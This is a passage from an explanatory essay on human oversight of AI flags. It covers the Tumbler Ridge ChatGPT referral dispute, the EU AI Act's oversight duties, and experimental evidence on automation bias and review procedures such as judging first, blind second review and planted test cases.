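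British Columbia gave a more damaging account when it sued the company in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers who read the conversations judged that the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leaders declined to make one. OpenAI's earlier statement is compatible with this because it gives the company's decision but not what anyone recommended. The claim remains an allegation, and OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported it.

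If the province is right, people higher up overruled a reviewer's warning, whereas in Baltimore County someone outside the review revived an alarm that the reviewers had dismissed. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats would help show how reasonable each judgement was, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give them to the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company did share them with the federal police after the shooting.

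We shouldn't judge the reviewers by what happened eight months later. CityNews also describes a banned account on the gaming platform Roblox, and posts on other sites about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. Together these are alarming, but no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI had seen them in June 2025. The reviewers had the conversations and some account details. No published report gives the monitoring system's score, so we can't say whether the flag was high-confidence or moderate-confidence.

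We also don't know how many other people had written similar things and never hurt anyone. Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because reporting one such case would have meant reporting thousands, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát*, a Vietnamese news report. Suppose 5,000 accounts looked equally worrying and one of their owners would attack a school if nobody intervened. If the police could always prevent the attack, referring all 5,000 would be worthwhile as long as the attack would do more than 4,999 times as much harm as a needless police visit. If they could prevent only one such attack in ten, it would have to be about 50,000 times as harmful.

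Many people would accept the first ratio to prevent a massacre, and some would accept the second. The choice depends on how many similar accounts there are and what the police can do with a tip, and the public knows neither. It also depends on whether reviewers can pick out the most dangerous accounts. If they can, police would visit far fewer than 5,000 families.

The requirement that a threat be imminent is easier to criticise without hindsight, because it concerns timing rather than the probability and harm used in the cost rule. Someone who is quite likely to attack a school next year poses a serious but not imminent risk, so a referral rule that requires imminence will exclude that person however clear the other signs are.

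OpenAI also lacked a good way to check. Its staff could reread the conversations, but much of the independent evidence was on other platforms or with people who knew the user. Closing the account did not bring that evidence together, and the complaint alleges that the shooter kept using ChatGPT through a second account. The police might have been able to connect this evidence, but they would have needed to receive the flag as an uncertain warning that called for background checks, with the reviewers' doubts included, and not as a report of a person about to kill.

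Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The company says it would now report an account like this one to the police under its updated rules, according to An ninh Thủ đô. That should catch more real threats, but probably also lead to many more needless police visits.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in policing and education, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the output too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight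 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The list includes systems that watch for cheating during tests, but it is less clear whether it includes a detector that a lecturer runs on coursework.

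Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In one of the face-comparison experiments, people followed the labels even when told to ignore them, so a warning in a manual may change little. The article also doesn't name the opposite error, dismissing correct flags, although a reviewer who interprets the output correctly should avoid both.

Its rule for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features is stricter. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. A second person would help if the first was careless, but two people who compare the same blurred still with the same licence photo may well make the same mistake, as the software and the contractor did in Detroit.

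The Act doesn't apply in Maryland, but the Kenwood alert shows a limit of Article 14. Three people with the training and authority to reverse the system's output did so within two minutes, which is the kind of oversight the article is meant to make possible. But the article doesn't require anyone to make sure everyone who received the alert learns of the reversal.

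## Review procedures meant to keep the human check independent

European law requires reviewers who know about automation bias and have the authority to overrule a tool. An organisation can also change the review itself to get a judgment that the flag hasn't shaped, for example by hiding the flag until the reviewer has made up her mind, or by asking a colleague to look at the case without it. In tests, the gains from these procedures have often been small, and some tests found none.

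### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known procedure makes reviewers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, or interrupting a quick decision so that people have to think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

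*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) tested it on 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. They also saw an AI's answer, without a confidence score, and were told the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

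The researchers then made the AI steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was broken. Half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

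The physicians' final answers were 81% correct in the first block of ten and 58% correct in the last. In the last block, those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so these figures are also the share of the AI's errors that each group caught.

The physicians who judged first recorded their unaided answers, which were about as accurate at the end as at the start. They often swapped a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answer held steady, but their confidence in those first answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so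 when asked directly.

These results are too uncertain to show that judging first does harm. The group that judged first scored 13 points lower in the last block, but a rough calculation from the spread of the scores gives a range from 2 points higher to 27 points lower. The two groups' averages over all 40 recordings barely differed, so judging first probably helped a little in the earlier blocks. The AI was also presented as 96% accurate, so this was a test of a high-confidence tool. Physicians might have kept more of their own answers if they had seen a score of 40%.

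An earlier experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), had more favourable results. It tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, ask for the advice or wait for it. Together, these reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing its advice with an explanation. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that cognitive forcing also made people follow the AI less when it was right, so overall they did no better than people without AI.

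### Flags that were right half the time

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested the procedure with flags much closer to the moderate band. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. A red triangle marked any finding in which the AI had at least 60% confidence, and these flags had a PPV of 52%. Eleven of the radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the flags and could revise their answers.

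Findings with AI confidence just above and just below 60% should look much the same, so a sudden jump at 60% in the share that radiologists call present suggests that the triangle itself influences their judgments. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start called 20% of findings present when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. Those who judged the findings before seeing the flags called 25% and 40% present.

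Judging first therefore seemed to halve the flag's influence, but mainly because the radiologists took little notice of the flags. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and changed their minds on about 5% of the findings where they disagreed with the AI. In those disagreements, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. That is a serious drawback for a moderate-confidence flag, because its best use is to prompt a further check.

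A smaller comparison in the paper, limited to findings on which radiologists usually agree, is more encouraging. Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer wrongly called 36% of the falsely flagged findings present, compared with 41% in the other group. They also recognised 92% of the correctly flagged findings, compared with 89%. Their extra mistakes were on findings the AI had correctly left unflagged, where seeing its answer earlier would have reassured them. With groups of eight and eleven people, this is only a hint that judging first may suit flagged cases better than unflagged ones.

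*From Tool to Teammate* also compared the two orders, in a randomised trial of clinicians working through diagnostic cases. The clinicians scored 75% without AI and higher with it in either order. The table shows all three comparisons.

| Study | AI alone | Final answers, AI shown first | Final answers, own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last ten recordings | 0% | 65% | 52% |
| X-rays of dogs | 94% | 91% | 90% |
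| Diagnostic cases | 87% | 85% | 82% |

None of the results in the table favours having people judge before they see the AI's output. In the last two rows, the AI did better than the people, so any procedure that made people follow it less was likely to reduce accuracy somewhat. The clinicians who saw the AI's output first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the difference in overall scores was not significant. The first row is more troubling because the AI was always wrong there, so an independent first opinion should have helped most.

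People's willingness to revise a first answer varies widely. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and were right in 379 of those. The veterinary radiologists hardly ever changed their answers, and the physicians in the heart-sound study changed theirs when they shouldn't have. Writing down a first answer ensures that the reviewer forms one, but whether she keeps it still depends on how well she understands the tool.

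How well cognitive forcing works may also depend on the reviewer's motivation. *To Trust or to Think* found that it helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The methods that reduce overreliance most also tend to annoy their users. The added time may be small, though, since both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

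### The effort of disagreeing

Reviewers who have formed their own view may still keep quiet about it if disagreeing means more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, tested this. In it, 2,784 people recruited online checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants saw the company's table and marked the AI's figure as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

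Participants who had to enter a figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more of its errors, the result most retellings mention, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort made people more reluctant to disagree without making them worse at the task overall. That reluctance is still harmful on balance where a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction.

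The experiment also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but this made no difference to how people treated the next seven. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small and too hard to win. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues didn't respond to payment for accuracy either, so bonuses look like a poor remedy for automation bias.

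Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier, and the sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This evidence doesn't justify recruiting only sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured suspicion. In a band where nine flags in ten are false, a sceptic who dismissed every flag would also be right most of the time, but would miss every real problem the flags had identified.

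### Forms that ask for reasons

Organisations often require a written reason when someone overrules a tool. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* proposes that users of an AI that reads prostate scans send a case to a radiologist and document the reason if the output doesn't seem to fit the scan. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "structured override protocols" to reduce automation bias. But Beck and colleagues' result suggests that such a protocol could increase this bias if reviewers can accept an output with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

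The problem is worse with moderate flags, because most of the right decisions are rejections. In the invented example, 810 of the 900 moderate flags are false. If a written reason takes two minutes, a reviewer who handles every flag correctly would spend 27 hours explaining rejections. Requiring reasons for acceptances too would add only three hours, and the form would no longer favour either answer.

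Whether reviewers accept or reject a flag, a good question to ask them is what other evidence they used. To answer it, the Detroit detective would have had to write that his witness had seen only the video the software had searched. A menu of ready-made reasons is quicker than a written answer, but reviewers may pick any reason that closes the window, as some of the Saudi doctors may have done.

Acting on a flag can also take more work than dismissing it. If a fraud flag takes three phone calls to act on and one click to dismiss, a busy analyst will be tempted to dismiss it. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections, so that nobody creates work for themselves by giving an honest answer. This requires a handover between the two groups, which can go badly wrong, as it did in the Kenwood case.

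### Explanations

Explaining why the tool flagged a case might help a reviewer judge whether its reasons are good, but according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the American public to decide whether to grant parole to people with a criminal record. The simulated AI advice they saw was right exactly half the time, no better than guessing. In one condition, a chart beside the advice showed how biased the AI supposedly was for or against an ethnic group. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

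Someone who ignored the advice completely would have agreed with it about 50% of the time, so the advice had some influence in both conditions. The study was too small to show whether the chart reduced that influence. Its results are compatible with anything from a 2-point rise in agreement to a fall of nearly 7 points, and a fall that large would have removed most of the advice's influence. The chart was also unusual as an explanation because it described the AI's general bias and gave no reasons for the advice about a particular person.

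The title's claim about fairness also calls for caution. Daish and colleagues measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and the average gap fell from 27 points without AI to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. People who were right 60% of the time for both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the differing numbers of decisions, but the observed gaps are similar enough to these that chance remains a plausible explanation.

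*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports a stronger test, with five studies and 731 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which students checked even very unreliable alarms when one glance at a heat image showed whether the alarm was correct.

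A useful explanation for a moderate-confidence flag gives the reviewer something specific to check. For example, a fraud analyst who reads "This card was used in two countries within an hour" can ask the cardholder about those payments. Highlighted sentences in an essay give the teacher nothing to check beyond the text the detector has already scored.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the flag

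In a *blind second review*, another person judges the case without seeing the flag or the first reviewer's verdict. Without blinding, agreement between the two reviewers is weaker evidence that they are right. Beck and colleagues warn that studies can overstate the quality of people's work if they measure it by how often people agree after seeing the same AI suggestion. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with one another more than those who judged each case before seeing them (0.55 against 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but were hardly any more accurate.

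The time needed for second reviews depends on which cases get one. If a review takes ten minutes, repeating it for all 900 moderate flags would take 150 hours. Repeating it only when the first reviewer wants to act would take about 16 hours, because at the rates assumed earlier she would act on 54 of the 90 real problems and about 40 of the 810 false flags. But the second reviewer would then know that the first had wanted to act on every case he received. Mixing in an equal number of cases that the first reviewer had cleared would hide her decisions and bring the total to about 31 hours.

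The organisation also has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose it acts only if both want to, and the second, who doesn't see the flag, would act on 40% of real problems and 2% of other cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, wrongful actions would fall from about 40 to one, but real problems caught would also fall, from 54 to 22. That might be acceptable before punishing a pupil, but it would be a terrible rule for cancer screening. In German breast screening, radiologists discuss their disagreements instead.

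Two people who read the same essay will often make the same mistake, even if one of them hasn't seen the score. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when she can also find new evidence, for example by talking to the pupil.

### Planted test cases

A manager can't tell from a reviewer's ordinary decisions how closely she is looking, because nobody yet knows the right answers. One solution is to plant cases whose answers are known. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests that anyone who relies on human oversight of AI should plant known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Neely hasn't tested this proposal, but the heart-sound study shows why someone should measure how well reviewers catch errors. Few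 of the physicians noticed that the AI was failing, so asking them whether it worked well would have revealed very little.

Organisations that try this should expect reviewers to miss many of the AI's errors. The physicians missed 35% to 48% of them in the last block. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

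The score depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A test with only typing errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes in general. For moderate-confidence flags, the test should include false flags on innocent cases that look bad, correct flags on real problems that look harmless, and real problems with no flag.

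Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely also takes many planted problems. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%, but at ten minutes each, those cases take about 17 hours to review, plus preparation time. Most organisations could spend that much time testing a team as a whole, but not testing each member.

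Planted cases can distort the behaviour they are meant to measure. In the invented example, only 30 of the 9,000 unflagged cases have a real problem. Adding 100 planted ones would make problems there more than four times as common, and reviewers who find something more often will probably stay more alert. The planted cases should therefore arrive over months. Someone must also withdraw each one before it causes harm, since a planted picture of a gun that reached fifteen people's phones could bring the police to a school.

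### Records for judging a moderate band

Few organisations can tell whether their moderate flags help, because they keep only the score and the final decision. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work over time. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price said that monitoring should cover how well the human and the AI perform together. Monitoring their joint performance on moderate flags requires four records for at least a sample of cases, in addition to the score and whether the reviewer saw it.

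*Recording the reviewer's view before the flag* shows whether the flag changed her mind, and in which direction. The middle-ear study recorded clinicians' first diagnoses and found that, after seeing the AI's advice, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. But 33 of those 46 had initially matched the AI's answer, so some of the changes were probably second thoughts that had little to do with its advice. Hiding the flag for a random share of cases, as in the net-effect calculation, helps separate second thoughts from changes caused by the flag. Since judging first can make people ignore flags, it may be wise to ask for a first view in only one case out of ten.

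*The action taken* should describe what the reviewer did rather than which button she pressed, because the two differed widely in the suicide-risk trial. A school would want to know whether the teacher opened the revision history, spoke to the pupil or lowered the mark, and in what order.

*The eventual outcome* has to be recorded for dismissed flags as well as those that led to action. With the rates above, 54 of the roughly 94 cases that reviewers act on are real, so an organisation that followed up only those cases might think its flags had a PPV of 57%, when the true figure is 10%. It would also miss the 36 real problems among the 806 dismissed flags. A random sample of 200 dismissed flags would include about nine of them. Whoever decides the outcome should not see the score, because a misconduct panel that relies on a detector's 45% score will tend to conclude that the detector was right.

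*A sample of unflagged cases* shows what the tool and the reviewer both missed, and it takes the most time of the four records. Checking 300 of the 9,000 unflagged cases would take 50 hours at ten minutes each and would turn up one real problem on average. Even if the check found none, as many as 1% of the unflagged cases could still be real problems. That would be 90, as many as in the whole moderate band. The organisation can learn more from the same 50 hours by drawing most of the sample from scores just below the threshold, where missed problems are likely to be most common, and then adjusting the totals for the uneven sampling.
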